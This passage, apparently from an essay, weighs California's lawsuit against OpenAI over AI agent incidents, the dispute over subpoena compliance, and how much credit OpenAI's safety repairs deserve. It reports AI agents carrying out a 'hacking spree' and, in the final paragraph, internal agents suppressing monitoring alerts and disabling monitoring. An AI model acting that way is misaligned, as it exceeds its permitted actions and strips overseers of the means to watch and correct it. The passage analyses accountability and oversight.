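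The state, however, accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigation, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI has replied to the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

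Both accounts could be partly true. A company chooses what goes into the reports it publishes, whereas a subpoena lets investigators choose what to request. The most useful documents for judging OpenAI are internal, such as the messages between the on-call staff in June and the approval to resume the tests in July. If OpenAI withheld those without a lawful reason, its published reports shouldn't earn it full credit for cooperation.

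But a company is entitled to withhold privileged legal advice and to object to an overly broad subpoena. California sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, which isn't long if the request covered dozens of incidents. A judge would need to see what the state requested, what OpenAI objected to, and whether OpenAI kept refusing after the objections were settled. Even deliberate stonewalling in October would be a separate wrong, like Cruise's false report, and wouldn't make the decision to resume the tests in July any more reckless.

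The timing of OpenAI's repairs also affects how much credit they deserve. OpenAI delayed some training, put its largest planned run on hold, and told staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI gave something up to take these steps, which makes them better evidence of sincerity than an apology. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day California sued, OpenAI also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. That may be a valuable safeguard, but it deserves less credit as a voluntary step if OpenAI knew the suit was coming.

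Boone reports that in early October, OpenAI said it had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Finding and disclosing this problem counts in OpenAI's favour, but the discovery also weakens the case for leniency. If OpenAI kept relying on the same monitors without fixing them, it could no longer claim that it hadn't been warned.
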